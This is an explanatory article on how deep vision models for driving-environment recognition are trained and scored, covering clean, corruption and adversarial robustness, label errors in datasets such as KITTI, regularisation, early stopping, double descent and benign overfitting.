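# Robustness, accuracy and perfect training scores in deep vision models for environment recognition

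## What does a recognition model do, and how is it scored?

Environment recognition means using a machine's sensor data to find and classify the objects, road surface and free space around it. Self-driving cars and mobile robots do much of this with deep vision models, which are many-layered neural networks that turn the pixels of a camera image into names and positions. Engineers train these networks on large collections of labelled images. They are commonly advised to keep a model's accuracy on its training images below 100%, on the grounds that a model that gets every image right has memorized them and will fail on new scenes. O'Reilly's *The machine learning paradox*, an essay from 2017 or earlier, gives the strongest version of this advice, claiming that a system with perfect accuracy on its training set "will always do poorly on the test set", however large the training set and however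 careful the engineer.

People who discuss this claim often mean different things by accuracy, and a model can reach 100% in one sense but fall far short in another. The essay warns about 100% accuracy on the training set. In June 2017, in a comment recorded in the *Timeline for Is there such a thing like the machine learning paradox?* on the question-and-answer site AI Stack Exchange, a reader objected that the essay gave no support for treating 100% accuracy on a test set as a bad sign. Autoware's *Perception component design*, a design document for an open-source driving system, lists "100% accuracy" among the things its developers do not aim for, where it means recognition on the road.

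### From a camera frame to a driving decision

*The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (2026) describes the classical driving system as a chain of modules. Perception detects and classifies objects, finds the drivable area and estimates the positions and speeds of other road users. Prediction forecasts their paths over the next several seconds. Planning then produces a trajectory for the vehicle, and control converts the trajectory into steering, throttle and braking commands.

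Suppose a forward-facing camera takes one frame as a car nears a junction. At 1920 by 1080 pixels, with three colour values per pixel, the frame is a grid of about 6.2 million numbers. The network passes these numbers through its layers, and the form of its output depends on the task.

For a traffic light, the model outputs a list of class scores. Autoware's *Perception component reference implementation design* describes how version 2.0.0 of the software recognises traffic lights. One program first projects the lights from a stored map into the image and marks rough regions where they should appear. A detection network, YOLOX, then narrows each region to the light itself, and a classifier determines the colour and any arrows. Such a classifier might give 0.97 to red, 0.02 to amber and 0.01 to green, and the system takes the class with the highest score.

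For cars and pedestrians, the model outputs a set of boxes, each with a position, a size, a class and a score. Software then discards boxes that score below a threshold. Autoware's camera-based detector, BEVDet, combines images from six cameras and keeps objects that score at least 0.2. A higher threshold would produce fewer false reports but more missed objects, and a lower one would do the opposite. Misrecognition means missing an object, reporting one that is not there, or giving an object the wrong class.

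Segmentation networks label each pixel as road, pavement, sky and so on. Autoware can use such labels to remove irrelevant points from the data of its lidar, a laser scanner that measures distances, before it groups the remaining points into objects. By default, Autoware detects objects mainly with lidar and uses cameras for traffic lights. A camera model is therefore often one of several sources of information.

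Detections then go to a tracker, which links them across frames. Autoware's tracker moves its existing tracks forward to the time of the new detections, matches tracks to detections, updates the matched tracks, deletes stale ones and starts new ones. It publishes the result ten times a second. A prediction module extends each track along the map's lanes. The planning module receives the predicted objects together with raw obstacle points, a map of blind spots and traffic signal states.

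If the detector misses a pedestrian in a single frame, the tracker can still keep a record of that pedestrian. But errors can also build up from one stage to the next. *Li-ViP3D++* (2026), which proposes a joint model for detection and path prediction, notes that modular systems still lack a practical way to prevent this within real-time limits. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) also warns that detection metrics may be only weakly related to planning. A typical detection score, for instance, counts a missed pedestrian behind a fence the same as one on the crossing.

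Newer systems merge many of these modules. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) explains that the robotaxi company has moved to fewer, larger models but rejects a single network that maps raw pixels straight to steering commands, because it is hard to understand how such a network reaches a decision. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes an encoder that fuses camera, lidar and radar data into objects, semantic information and learned numerical representations. A decoder uses these to predict what other road users will do and to generate trajectories, which a separate layer checks. Because the design still produces explicit objects, engineers can compare them with what was really on the road.

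### Training and the division of the data

Training adjusts the network's parameters, often many millions of numbers, to reduce a loss. The loss is a measure of how badly the outputs fit the labels. For classification the usual choice is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the score that the model gives to the correct class. A score of 0.9 for the correct class costs about 0.11, and a score of 0.1 costs about 2.30. With parameters θ and n training images x₁ … xₙ with labels y₁ … yₙ, training looks for the θ that minimises

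L(θ) = −(1/n) Σᵢ log p_θ(yᵢ | xᵢ),

where p_θ(yᵢ | xᵢ) is the score for the correct class. In practice the training program takes a small batch of images, computes how a slight change in each parameter would alter the loss on that batch, and moves every parameter a short step in the direction that lowers it. It repeats this over the whole training set many times. Detection networks follow the same procedure with extra terms in the loss for the position and size of the boxes.

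Training accuracy, also called the training recognition rate, is the share of training images that the model classifies correctly. It is coarser than the loss because, with two classes, a score of 0.51 for the correct class counts as much as a score of 0.99. A model can therefore reach 100% training accuracy, called interpolation, while its loss is still well above zero. Engineers can continue training long after that point.

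Engineers hold some data back from training to measure how the model does on other images. They use a validation set to choose settings such as the size of the network or when to stop training, and a test set for the final measurement. The EU's AI Act divides data the same way. Its definitions, which the European Commission reproduces online as *Article 3*, describe training data as data for fitting a system's learnable parameters. Validation data are for tuning the rest of the learning process, among other things to prevent overfitting, which means fitting details of the training data in a way that makes results on new data worse. Testing data are for an independent evaluation before the system goes on the market.

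The division between training, validation and test data is easy to spoil. If a team tries fifty models on the test set and keeps the best, the test set has become a second validation set and the winning score is too high. In driving footage, neighbouring video frames are almost identical, so a random split of the frames puts near-copies of the training images into the test set. A model that has only memorised its training images will then score well. Splitting by journey or by place avoids this.

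### Error and accuracy

Let f be a classifier, and let x be an image with true label y, drawn at random from some distribution D of images and labels. The error of f is the probability of a wrong answer:

R(f) = P[f(x) ≠ y].

Accuracy is 1 − R(f). Nobody can run a model on every possible image, so engineers estimate accuracy as the share of test images that the model gets right. This share is called test accuracy, and also clean accuracy when the test images are unaltered. For a result of 95% on 10,000 independent test images, the uncertainty from chance alone is about 0.4 percentage points either way. Training accuracy is the same share measured on the training images. It does not estimate R(f) in the same way, because the model's parameters were fitted to those images.

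Detection and segmentation need other scores. A detection benchmark usually counts a predicted box as correct if its class is right and its overlap with the true box (the shared area divided by the combined area) passes a threshold such as 0.5. It then computes average precision, which summarises what fraction of the predicted boxes are correct and what fraction of the objects the model finds as the confidence threshold varies. Segmentation is usually scored by mean intersection over union. This score divides the number of pixels that both the model and the label assign to a class by the number that either assigns to it, then averages the results over the classes.

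All these figures depend on D. *Inspect, Understand, Overcome* (Houben, Abrecht and colleagues, 2021), a survey of safety methods for neural networks, says that machine learning classically assumes training and test data come from the same distribution, and that real applications often violate this assumption. The *Machine Learning Quality Management Guideline* from Japan's National Institute of Advanced Industrial Science and Technology (AIST) accounts for this by separating correctness, which is how well a model does on its training, validation and test data, from stability, which is how well it does on inputs outside all of them, including inputs with natural or adversarial noise. Under that scheme, even excellent test accuracy is evidence only of correctness.

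### Three properties called robustness

Robustness has no single definition in this field. *Deep Neural Networks and Data for Automated Driving* (Fingscheidt, Gottschalk and Houben, 2022) uses the term for high performance under varying weather and light, dirt on the sensors, any kind of domain shift and adversarial attacks. Fraunhofer IKS's *Dependable Environment Perception* describes a model as robust if minor changes to the input lead only to minor changes in the output. Taken literally, this second definition would make a model that answers "car" to every image perfectly robust, so useful measures also take the correct label into account.

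**Adversarial robustness** concerns the worst small change. An adversarial perturbation is a small alteration of an image, chosen to make the model err. Sanyal, Dokania and colleagues (2020), in *How benign is benign overfitting?*, define the adversarial error as the probability that the model gives a wrong answer somewhere in a small ball around the image. With ε for the radius of the ball,

R_adv,ε(f) = P[there is a z with ‖z − x‖ ≤ ε and f(z) ≠ y].

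Robust accuracy is 1 − R_adv,ε(f), and it means little without the value of ε and the distance measure. A common distance measure is the largest change to any single pixel value. *VanillaBench* (2026), which compares robust and ordinary models, limits this change to 8 steps on the 0–255 brightness scale for CIFAR-10, a collection of very small photographs in ten classes, and to 4 steps for the larger photographs of ImageNet. In practice, researchers run an attack program that searches for a harmful z. The search can miss a harmful z that exists, so measured robust accuracy is an upper limit on the true value.

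**Corruption robustness** is about changes that nobody chose, such as fog, blur and sensor noise. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, define it as an average: draw a corruption c according to how often it occurs in the world, apply it to the images and record the accuracy,

E_c[P(f(c(x)) = y)].

Their benchmark, ImageNet-C, approximates this by using a computer to apply 15 kinds of corruption, each at five levels of severity, to ImageNet's validation images. The synthetic fog, for example, is different for each image. Hendrycks and Dietterich measure both how often a model errs on corrupted images and how much worse it does on them than on clean ones. ResNet-50 made fewer errors than the older AlexNet on both clean and corrupted images, but it was no more robust relative to its clean error.

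**Performance under distribution shift** is accuracy on data from a different distribution D′, where the scenes themselves may differ from those in training. Houben and colleagues' examples include changed weather, a different camera set-up in the car, a change in how often each class appears, and a vehicle meeting a carnival or a cycling race. The border with corruption robustness is not fixed, and *An Investigation of Visual Foundation Models Robustness* (2025) counts lighting and weather as distribution shift. A workable rule is to count a change as a corruption only if the scene stays the same. Synthetic fog added to an existing test photograph is therefore a corruption, but photographs taken on a foggy morning are a shift because headlights are on and traffic moves differently too.

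### One model, four scores

In the following hypothetical example, a classifier for road objects has 100,000 training images and 10,000 test images, and engineers score it in four ways.

| Score | Images | Right answers | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training accuracy | 100,000 training images | 100,000 | 100% |
| Clean accuracy | 10,000 test images | 9,500 | 95% |
| Accuracy in fog | the same 10,000 with synthetic fog | 6,000 | 60% |
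| Robust accuracy | the same 10,000, each with the worst perturbation of at most 4 brightness steps | 100 | 1% |

In the notation above, R(f) is about 0.05 and R_adv,ε(f) is about 0.99. These values are consistent because each row tests the model on different inputs.

The 100% training accuracy in the top row does not determine the values in the other rows. Any model can reach 100% with the help of a lookup table that holds every training image and its label, provided no image appears twice with different labels. When an incoming image matches a stored one pixel for pixel, the system returns the stored label, and otherwise it runs the model as before. Clean accuracy stays the same, whether it was 95% or 40%, unless the test set contains exact copies of training images. Sanyal and colleagues use a classifier of this type in a theoretical argument. Real networks contain no such table, so experiments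 are needed to find out what happens to them when they reach 100%.

Robust accuracy cannot exceed clean accuracy. The unaltered image is itself within distance ε, so an image that the model already gets wrong also counts as an adversarial error. In the example, robust accuracy could therefore be anywhere from 0% to 95%. In *VanillaBench*, the CIFAR-10 models that had undergone adversarial training (training on images altered to raise the loss as much as possible) had clean accuracy between 82% and 94% and robust accuracy between 27% and 64%.

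Accuracy in fog and robust accuracy can differ because the first is an average and the second is a worst case. If one in a million of the permitted perturbations changes the answer for every test image, a test that tries one random perturbation on each of 10,000 images has about a 1% chance of finding any failure, while the adversarial error is 100%. *Are Adversarial Robustness and Common Perturbation Robustness Independent Attributes?* (2019) reviews earlier proofs that networks can withstand random noise and still be vulnerable to attack. High robust accuracy does not guarantee high accuracy in fog either, because fog can shift a pixel by a hundred brightness steps, far outside a limit of four.

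Medical image models show the same gap. In *Extending ZACH-ViT to Robust Medical Imaging* (2026), the model ZACH-ViT kept 0.92 of its clean performance under common corruptions and 0.18 under a strong attack that searches for a harmful perturbation in many small steps. Another model, ABMIL, kept more in both cases, 0.96 and 0.30, but its clean performance was weaker on most of the datasets. Ranking models by the share of performance they keep can reverse the order given by their absolute scores. The classifier in the table keeps 63% of its clean accuracy in fog. A classifier that fell from 70% to 58% in fog would keep 83% but still recognise fewer objects.

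*CNS-Bench* (2025), which tests image classifiers under gradually stronger changes, found that accuracy on ordinary images and accuracy on shifted ones are correlated, although they need not be. Larger models lost less accuracy under shift, and their better accuracy on ordinary images explained the advantage. Accuracy on ordinary images is therefore a fair first guide for an engineer comparing how models will handle distribution shift. Adversarial robustness is less consistently related to performance under shift. *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness* (2026) cites earlier work in which adversarial training made models worse under shift, and identifies conditions in which adversarial perturbations make them better.

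## Why do engineers stop short of perfect training accuracy?

The usual case for stopping short of 100% training accuracy comes from classical statistics. It has four steps:

1. Training data contain noise. In image recognition, much of it is label noise, meaning wrong labels in a dataset.
2. A flexible enough model can fit the noise as well as the real pattern.
3. The same noise does not recur in new data, so whatever the model learned from it is useless there.
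4. Past some point, therefore, a closer fit to the training data makes predictions on new data worse.

For neural networks, the second step is well established. In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016), Zhang, Bengio and colleagues gave every CIFAR-10 training image a random label and trained five networks on these images. All five exceeded 99% training accuracy and three reached 100%, while test accuracy stayed near 10%, the rate for guessing among ten classes. Zhang and colleagues also proved that a two-layer network with 2n + d weights can fit any labels on n distinct images of d numbers each. For 1,000 images of CIFAR-10's size, 5,072 weights are enough, and one of the networks in the experiment had about 1.65 million.

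### An example with 20 wrong labels

Suppose a training set has 1,000 images, each labelled "pedestrian" or "cyclist", and 20 of the labels are wrong. A model that has learned the true rule classifies every image correctly, so its output matches only the 980 correct labels and its training accuracy is 98%. To reach 100%, it would have to learn 20 exceptions, such as classifying one particular cyclist as a pedestrian.

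The harm depends on how many new images each exception affects. If the model applies an exception only to the exact training image, new images are unaffected. If it also applies exceptions to similar images, and the 20 exceptions together cover 2% of new images, the model gets that 2% wrong. The classical argument assumes that the model applies exceptions to similar images, but experiments have found many networks that fit their training data exactly and still do well on new images.

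Wrong labels also distort the test score. If a random 2% of the test labels are wrong too, the model with the true rule scores about 98%. The model with the spreading exceptions scores about 96%, because its prediction matches the recorded label only when both are right (0.98 × 0.98) or both are wrong (0.02 × 0.02).

A training accuracy of 98% does not prove that a model has learned the true rule. On a training set of 1,000 images with 20 wrong labels, a model could score 98% while fitting all 20 wrong labels and failing on 20 correctly labelled cyclists in poor light.

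### The bias–variance trade-off

The mathematics behind the argument is simplest for a model that estimates a number, such as the distance to the car ahead. Let the recorded distance for image x be y = g(x) + noise, where g(x) is the true distance and the noise has mean zero and variance σ². Imagine training the same model on many different training sets from the same source, and let f̂(x) be its estimate. Its expected squared error on a new image is

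E[(y − f̂(x))²] = (g(x) − E[f̂(x)])² + Var[f̂(x)] + σ².

The first term is the square of the bias, which is the gap between the average estimate and the truth. It is large when the model is too rigid to fit the real pattern. The second term is the variance, which measures how much the estimate changes from one training set to another. It is large when the model fits the noise in each set. The last term is the noise in the new measurement, which no model can remove.

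The k-nearest neighbours method illustrates the trade-off between bias and variance. It finds the k training images most similar to the new one and averages their recorded distances, which gives a variance of σ²/k. With k = 1, the method fits the training data perfectly because it returns the stored value for every training image. Noise then contributes 2σ² to its error on a new image. With k = 10, noise contributes only 1.1σ², but the bias usually grows because the tenth most similar image may show a car much further away. The best k balances the two effects. Without noise, averaging would not help and k = 1 would usually be best, so the argument against a perfect fit depends heavily on the recorded distances being noisy.

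This decomposition holds only for squared error, but it gives a useful intuition for other losses, such as cross-entropy (Grosse, *CSC321 Lecture 9*).

For classifiers, statistical learning theory supplies a guarantee of a different form. It depends on the capacity of a class of models, which Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026), in *Benign Interpolation and Occam's Razor*, describe as roughly how flexibly the class can fit any possible training sample. With high probability, every model f in the class satisfies

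R(f) ≤ R̂(f) + c,

where R(f) is the error on new images, R̂(f) is the error on the training images, and c is an allowance that grows with capacity and shrinks as the training set grows. Suppose a simple class offers a model with 2% training error and an allowance of 3 percentage points, while a complex class offers a perfect fit with an allowance of 10. The guaranteed error is at most 5% for the first and 10% for the second, so an engineer relying on the guarantee would accept the worse fit. For modern deep networks, however, Sterkenburg and colleagues note that the allowance is too large for the guarantee to mean anything.

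### How many labels are wrong in real datasets?

In *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021) measured label errors in ten widely used datasets, six of them image datasets. They had a model predict the class of each example without training on that example's label, and flagged the examples where the prediction conflicted strongly with the label. Five paid workers then reviewed each flagged example, except in the two largest datasets, where only a random sample of the flagged examples was reviewed. A label counted as an error if fewer than three of the five workers agreed with it.

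| Dataset | Contents | Label errors |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | handwritten digits | 0.15% |
| CIFAR-10 | small photographs, 10 classes | 0.54% |
| Caltech-256 | photographs of objects | 1.54% |
| ImageNet | photographs, 1,000 classes | 5.83% |
| CIFAR-100 | small photographs, 100 classes | 5.85% |
| QuickDraw | sketches | 10.12% |

Northcutt and colleagues give 3.3% as a lower bound on the average label error rate across all ten datasets, because nobody checked the examples that the model did not flag. Most of the figures are for test or validation images, but similar rates are likely in training sets that the same people labelled in the same way.

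Some label errors have no obvious correction. Of the 2,916 errors in ImageNet's validation set, workers agreed on a different label for 1,428. In 597 cases they saw both the original class and the model's suggestion in the picture, in 293 they saw neither, and in the rest they reached no majority. Some of what counts as label noise is therefore real ambiguity, and "100% correct" has no clear meaning for those images.

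The most common fault in driving datasets is a missing label. Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2025), in *From Label Error Detection to Correction*, rechecked the pedestrians in KITTI, a dataset of street scenes, and found that at least 18% of the labels were missing or inaccurate. Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2026), in *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete*, relabelled all seven of KITTI's main object classes and rechecked Cityscapes, another street dataset. By their broadest count, the original labels missed 41.5% of the visible objects in KITTI and 11.1% in Cityscapes. The KITTI figure includes objects in regions that the original annotators had deliberately marked as "don't care". A stricter count included only objects at least 40 pixels high on which the new annotators largely agreed. By that count, missing boxes equalled 2.4% of the original number of labels in KITTI and 3.6%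 in Cityscapes, and boxes with the wrong class equalled 1.2% and 0.1%.

Missing labels are especially harmful in training. If a pedestrian has no box, the training program treats that part of the image as background and raises the loss whenever the detector reports a person there. A detector that fits such labels perfectly has learned to miss that pedestrian.

These errors also weaken the third step of the classical argument, because many of them recur in new data. If annotators regularly skip small or distant cars, they skip them in the test set too, and a model that copies the habit gets a better test score. Penquitt and colleagues found signs of this in KITTI. YOLOv8-L, a detector trained on the original labels, had an average precision of 74.7% against those labels and 26.7% against the new ones. Grounding DINO, a detector that finds objects from text descriptions, rose from 29.2% to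 39.4% under the new labels, probably because some of its apparent false detections were real objects that the original annotators had left out.

Northcutt and colleagues saw a similar effect in ImageNet, where larger models reproduced the wrong test labels more often than smaller ones. They advise engineers to correct at least the test labels before comparing models. That is expensive for driving data. *A Survey on Autonomous Driving Datasets* (2024) puts the original labelling of the nuScenes dataset at about 7,937 hours and 100,000 US dollars. Automated searches can reduce the work, but in the 2025 study of KITTI's pedestrians even the best methods missed up to 66% of the errors.

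### What regularisation does to training accuracy

Regularisation is any change to training meant to improve results on new data, though it often makes the model fit the training data less closely. In 2016, Zhang and colleagues trained Inception v3, an image classifier, on ImageNet with three kinds of regularisation switched on or off. Later models score higher, but the results show that training and test accuracy are only loosely connected.

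| Regularisation | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.53% | 59.80% |
| Weight decay only | 90.60% | 67.18% |
| Data augmentation only | 92.33% | 72.95% |
| Augmentation, dropout and weight decay | 92.18% | 77.84% |

The network with the highest training accuracy did worst on new images, as the classical argument predicts. Among the other three, training accuracy is a poor guide to test accuracy. The network with the lowest training accuracy came third on the test. The last two rows differ by only 0.15 points in training accuracy but almost 5 points in test accuracy, so engineers could not have picked the best network with a rule such as "stop at 92%".

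**Weight decay** penalises large parameters. The training program minimises

L(θ) + (λ/2)‖θ‖²

instead of L(θ) alone, where ‖θ‖² is the sum of the squared parameters and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Each training step then also pulls every parameter slightly towards zero, so a parameter stays large only if that lowers the loss enough to pay for it. On ImageNet, weight decay alone cut training accuracy by about 9 points. On CIFAR-10, a smaller version of the same network reached 100% with or without it, and test accuracy without augmentation was 86.03% with weight decay and 85.75% without.

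**Dropout** sets randomly chosen outputs of a layer to zero at each training step, so the network cannot rely on any single one of them. Once training ends, the full network is used. Dropout makes the training images harder to fit, but a large network can still memorise them. Inception v3, trained with both dropout and weight decay, fitted 91.18% of a set of entirely random ImageNet labels.

**Data augmentation** trains the model on altered copies of the images, such as random crops or versions with different brightness. This teaches the model to give the same answer despite such changes, and it makes memorisation harder because the exact pixels vary each time. Random crops raised the small Inception network's test accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 85.75% to 89.31%, while its training accuracy stayed at 100%.

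When engineers use augmentation or dropout, the accuracy displayed during training is often computed on altered images or with parts of the network switched off, which usually lowers it. To find the actual training accuracy, an engineer has to run the finished model on the original training images.

**Label smoothing** changes the target that the model tries to match. Ordinary training asks for a score of 1 for the labelled class and 0 for the others. *Rethinking the Inception Architecture for Computer Vision* (2015) introduced a softer target for class k,

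q′(k) = (1 − ε)δ(k, y) + ε/K,

where K is the number of classes, ε is a small constant, and δ(k, y) is 1 if k is the labelled class y and 0 otherwise. With ten classes and ε = 0.1, the labelled class has a target of 0.91 and each of the others 0.01. A model that matches these targets exactly still gives the labelled class its highest score, so its training accuracy is 100%, although its loss cannot fall below about 0.50.

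Label smoothing improved test error by about 0.2 percentage points in the original ImageNet experiments. *When Does Label Smoothing Help?* (Müller, Kornblith and Hinton, 2019) also reports little change in accuracy, which rose from 72.1% to 72.7% on CIFAR-100 and stayed at 80.9% on ImageNet. The clearer benefit was in calibration, which is how well a model's confidence matches the share of answers it gets right. On CIFAR-100, the average gap between the two fell from 0.150 to 0.024. Calibration matters for detectors because their scores have to pass a threshold.

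**Early stopping** ends training, or keeps an earlier version of the model, when results on held-out data stop improving. In the basic recipe from Prechelt's *Early Stopping*, the engineer checks the validation error every few epochs (passes through the training images), stops training when it rises, and keeps the parameters from the previous check.

Real validation curves are too uneven for this simple version. One of Prechelt's examples had 16 local minima before severe overfitting began at about epoch 400, and the best point was epoch 205. Prechelt therefore tested rules that tolerate some deterioration. One of them stops when

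100 × (E_val(t) / E_best(t) − 1)

exceeds a chosen threshold, where E_val(t) is the validation error at epoch t and E_best(t) is the lowest so far. Over 1,296 training runs with small networks, slower rules gave about 4% better results on new data on average and took about four times as long.

How much early stopping helps depends on the amount of data. Amari, Murata and colleagues (1995) showed theoretically that the gain is small when training data are very plentiful, even if the engineer knows the best time to stop. In the experiments by Zhang and colleagues, the unregularised ImageNet network peaked at 63.16% test accuracy and ended at 59.80%, so stopping at the peak might have preserved about 3 points. On CIFAR-10 they saw no potential benefit. Early stopping lowers the final training accuracy only if the best validation result comes before the model has fitted everything. Early stopping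 has a larger role in adversarial training, where error on perturbed test images can rise as training continues.

### A ceiling or a by-product

An engineer who says "we stopped at 98%" may have set a ceiling, deciding in advance that training accuracy must not exceed 98%, or may have chosen the model with the best validation result, which happened to have a training accuracy of 98%. In the following hypothetical example, an engineer saves a model every 20 epochs in two projects with different data.

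| Epoch | Project A, training | Project A, validation | Project B, training | Project B, validation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 95% | 90% | 95% | 90% |
| 40 | 98% | 93% | 98% | 93% |
| 60 | 99.6% | 92% | 99.6% | 94% |
| 80 | 100% | 91% | 100% | 95% |

Selecting a checkpoint by validation accuracy gives epoch 40 in project A and epoch 80 in project B. A 98% ceiling on training accuracy gives epoch 40 in both, which lowers project B's validation accuracy by two points. The engineer would also have to know the share of wrong labels in advance to set the ceiling well, and even then could not control which images the model gets wrong.

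The documented practice is to select models by their validation results, and any training accuracy below 100% is a by-product of that choice. Wolfram's *Training Neural Networks with Regularization*, a guide for users of its software, describes an option that returns the network with the best validation performance. Duke University's *Improving Neural Network Generalization*, a set of lecture slides, calls stopping on validation results "arguably the most widely used regularization method". The accompanying notes specify that training ends when validation error reaches its lowest point, even if the training loss would continue to fall.

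The closest thing to a deliberate limit is a method called flooding, from Ishida, Yamane and colleagues (2020), in *Do We Need Zero Training Loss After Achieving Zero Training Error?*. It replaces the training loss L(θ) with

|L(θ) − b| + b,

where b is a small positive number. While the loss is above b, training lowers it as usual. Once the loss falls below b, training pushes it back up, so it hovers around b. This puts a floor under the loss but does not cap accuracy, because a model can reach 100% training accuracy while its loss is still above b. Ishida and colleagues recommend choosing b by validation accuracy, so the limit itself depends on held-out data.

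Perfect training accuracy is still a useful warning when engineers know that some labels are wrong, because it means the model has fitted the wrong labels too. It also makes those labels harder to find, because the model's predictions match them. A search for label errors therefore needs predictions from a model that was not trained on the labels being checked.

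## Does perfect training accuracy make a model worse on new images?

Perfect training accuracy does not by itself make a model worse on new images. The share of wrong labels and the size of the network relative to its dataset matter more. O'Reilly's essay takes the opposite view and attributes it to the 2016 paper by Zhang and colleagues, but networks in that paper reached 100% training accuracy on CIFAR-10 and still classified most new images correctly.

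| Network | Training labels | Regularisation | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception | original | random crops, weight decay | 100% | 89.05% |
| Small Inception | original | none | 100% | 85.75% |
| AlexNet | original | none | 100% | 76.07% |
| Fully connected, three hidden layers | original | none | 100% | 52.39% |
| Small Inception | random | none | 100% | 9.78% |

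Later networks score higher on CIFAR-10, but these older figures are enough to refute the claim that perfect training accuracy always makes a model worse on new images. All five networks had the same training accuracy, while their test accuracy differed by up to 79 points. The last row comes from the random-label experiment described earlier, in which the labels had no relationship to the images for the network to learn. The fully connected network also did poorly, but its design doesn't account for which pixels are neighbours, a serious handicap with images.

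Zhang and colleagues also replaced only some of the labels with random ones. Training accuracy stayed at 100% as the share of random labels grew, but test error rose steadily, so the extra errors came from the wrong labels.

The essay supports its claim with the analogy that anyone can find an equation whose curve passes through a given set of points, but the curve doesn't help predict the next point. Trefethen (2026) gives an example of such curve fitting in *Double Descent*, where he samples the function tanh(10x) at 51 evenly spaced points and fits polynomials of degree 0 to 100. As the degree rises, the fit first improves, and then the polynomials start to swing wildly between the points. A polynomial of degree 50 has just enough coefficients to pass through all 51 points. Above that degree, many polynomials pass through them all, and the error falls again. The essay's warning therefore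 applies to curves with barely enough coefficients to fit the data, but not to curves with many more.

### Double descent

Neural networks show the same pattern, called double descent. As a network grows, its test error falls, rises to a peak and then falls again. The peak lies near the interpolation threshold, where the network can only just fit its training set.

Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Double Descent*, trained versions of the image classifier ResNet18 on CIFAR-10 for 4,000 epochs each, after giving 15% of the training images a wrong label. The versions ranged from very narrow to the standard width. Test error peaked at about the width where training error approached zero, and wider networks did better again. To predict where the peak falls, Nakkiran and colleagues define the effective model complexity of a training procedure T as the largest number of images it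 can fit almost perfectly:

EMC(T) = max{n : the average training error of T on n images is at most ε}.

They use ε = 0.1 and hypothesize that a larger network or longer training lowers test error when the EMC is well below or well above the actual number of training images. When the two numbers are close, they expect that the same change can lower or raise test error.

Longer training raises the effective model complexity (EMC), so a single large network can go through the whole double descent curve in one run. Its test error falls, rises as the network begins to fit the last labels, and then falls again. In some runs with 10% label noise, the final error was lower than the first minimum. A medium-sized network that only just fits the training data by the end of the run never reaches the second descent, so early stopping helps.

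Nakkiran and colleagues suggest that label noise sharpens the peak because a network at the threshold has effectively only one way to fit every label. Fitting the wrong labels then distorts its answers on many other images. A much larger network has many ways to fit the same labels, and training tends to find one that fits the wrong labels with little effect on other images. This account has mathematical support for linear models, but for deep networks it remains an intuition. In one experiment that fits the account well, averaging the predictions of several networks helped a great deal near the threshold, as expected if each network is distorted differently.

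Noise also makes the training set harder to fit, which moves the threshold. *Unraveling the Enigma of Double Descent* (2023) reports that the peak on CIFAR-10 grew and shifted towards larger networks as added noise increased from 0% to 10% and 20%. A peak can also occur without added noise. Under that condition, Nakkiran and colleagues found a clear peak on CIFAR-100 but only a plateau on CIFAR-10. They regard added noise as one way of making a dataset harder for the model to represent.

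The peak over training time seems to depend more on label noise. *When and how epochwise double descent happens* (2021) reports no peak at any network width when less than 2.5% of the labels were random. In *Two Speeds of Learning*, Chou, Uzdelewicz and colleagues (2026) reproduced the peak with added label noise and found that it disappeared when they removed the noise. CIFAR-10's label error rate is well below 2.5%, so the peak is unlikely with labels that clean. ImageNet's rate is higher, but its errors are not random, so the 2.5% limit may not apply.

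In double descent, test error peaks when a model has almost fitted its training data, so stopping just short of 100% training accuracy may be the worst choice if the labels are noisy. Stopping at the best validation result avoids most of this problem. Nakkiran and colleagues found that many of the double-descent effects they observed disappear with optimal early stopping, though test error still peaked as network size increased in one case, ResNets on CIFAR-100 without added label noise.

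More training data can also fail to help near the threshold. For some sizes of a five-layer image network trained to completion, four times as many training images brought no improvement. Fitting more images perfectly requires a larger network, so adding images can raise the threshold to the size of a network that was previously well above it.

### Benign overfitting

On the far side of the threshold, a network can fit wrong labels exactly and still do well on new images. Researchers call this benign overfitting. *Benign, Tempered, or Catastrophic* (2022) distinguishes three ways in which a model that fits noisy data perfectly can behave as the training set grows without limit:

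- **Benign:** its error approaches the lowest error that any model could achieve.
- **Tempered:** its error settles at a constant level above that.
- **Catastrophic:** its predictions become useless, as the classical argument would lead one to expect.

The nearest-neighbour method, which copies the label of the nearest training image, gives a simple example of tempered overfitting. If the classes are well separated and 2% of the training labels are wrong, the method mislabels about 2% of new images. A larger training set does not help, because the added labels are wrong just as often. Overfitting is benign only if the share of new images affected by wrong labels shrinks towards zero as the training set grows.

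Overfitting in real networks seems to lie between benign and tempered. *From Tempered to Benign Overfitting in ReLU Neural Networks* (2023) cites an experiment in which a three-layer network's error on clean test data rose almost in proportion to the label noise. It also proves that overfitting in simple two-layer networks is tempered when each input is a single number and becomes benign when inputs have very many dimensions.

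In *Benign Overfitting in Classification*, Wen, Teng and Zhang (2022) compared training on two standard image datasets. ResNet18 fitted all of CIFAR-10 within 200 epochs without a decline in its validation results. When they trained ResNet50 on ImageNet for 500 epochs instead of the usual 90, the best model came from the middle of the run. After that, validation loss rose while training loss kept falling.

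Wen and colleagues attribute the difference to label noise and the number of parameters per image. ResNet50 has roughly ten million parameters for about a million ImageNet images, a ratio they call mild. For a simplified linear model with a fixed ratio of this kind, they prove that a perfect fit is harmless when the labels are clean but adds error when they are noisy. They also prove that more data does not remove this added error, while stopping training early avoids it.

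Their experiments on CIFAR-10 agree with the theory. When they added random labels, validation accuracy rose at first and then dropped sharply. With 20% noise, widening the network improved the final result but barely changed the best result during training. A larger network therefore lost less accuracy when trained for too long, but had no advantage over a smaller one stopped at the right time.

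### Does simplicity explain it?

Many different models can fit the same training set perfectly, and most of them would fail on new images. The usual explanation for benign overfitting is that training favours the simple ones among them. Mathematicians have proved part of this for linear regression with at least as many features as examples, where stochastic gradient descent, the training method described earlier, finds the perfect fit with the smallest parameters. One analysis describes the resulting model as the sum of a smooth part, which makes good predictions, and narrow spikes, which fit the noise but affect almost no new data.

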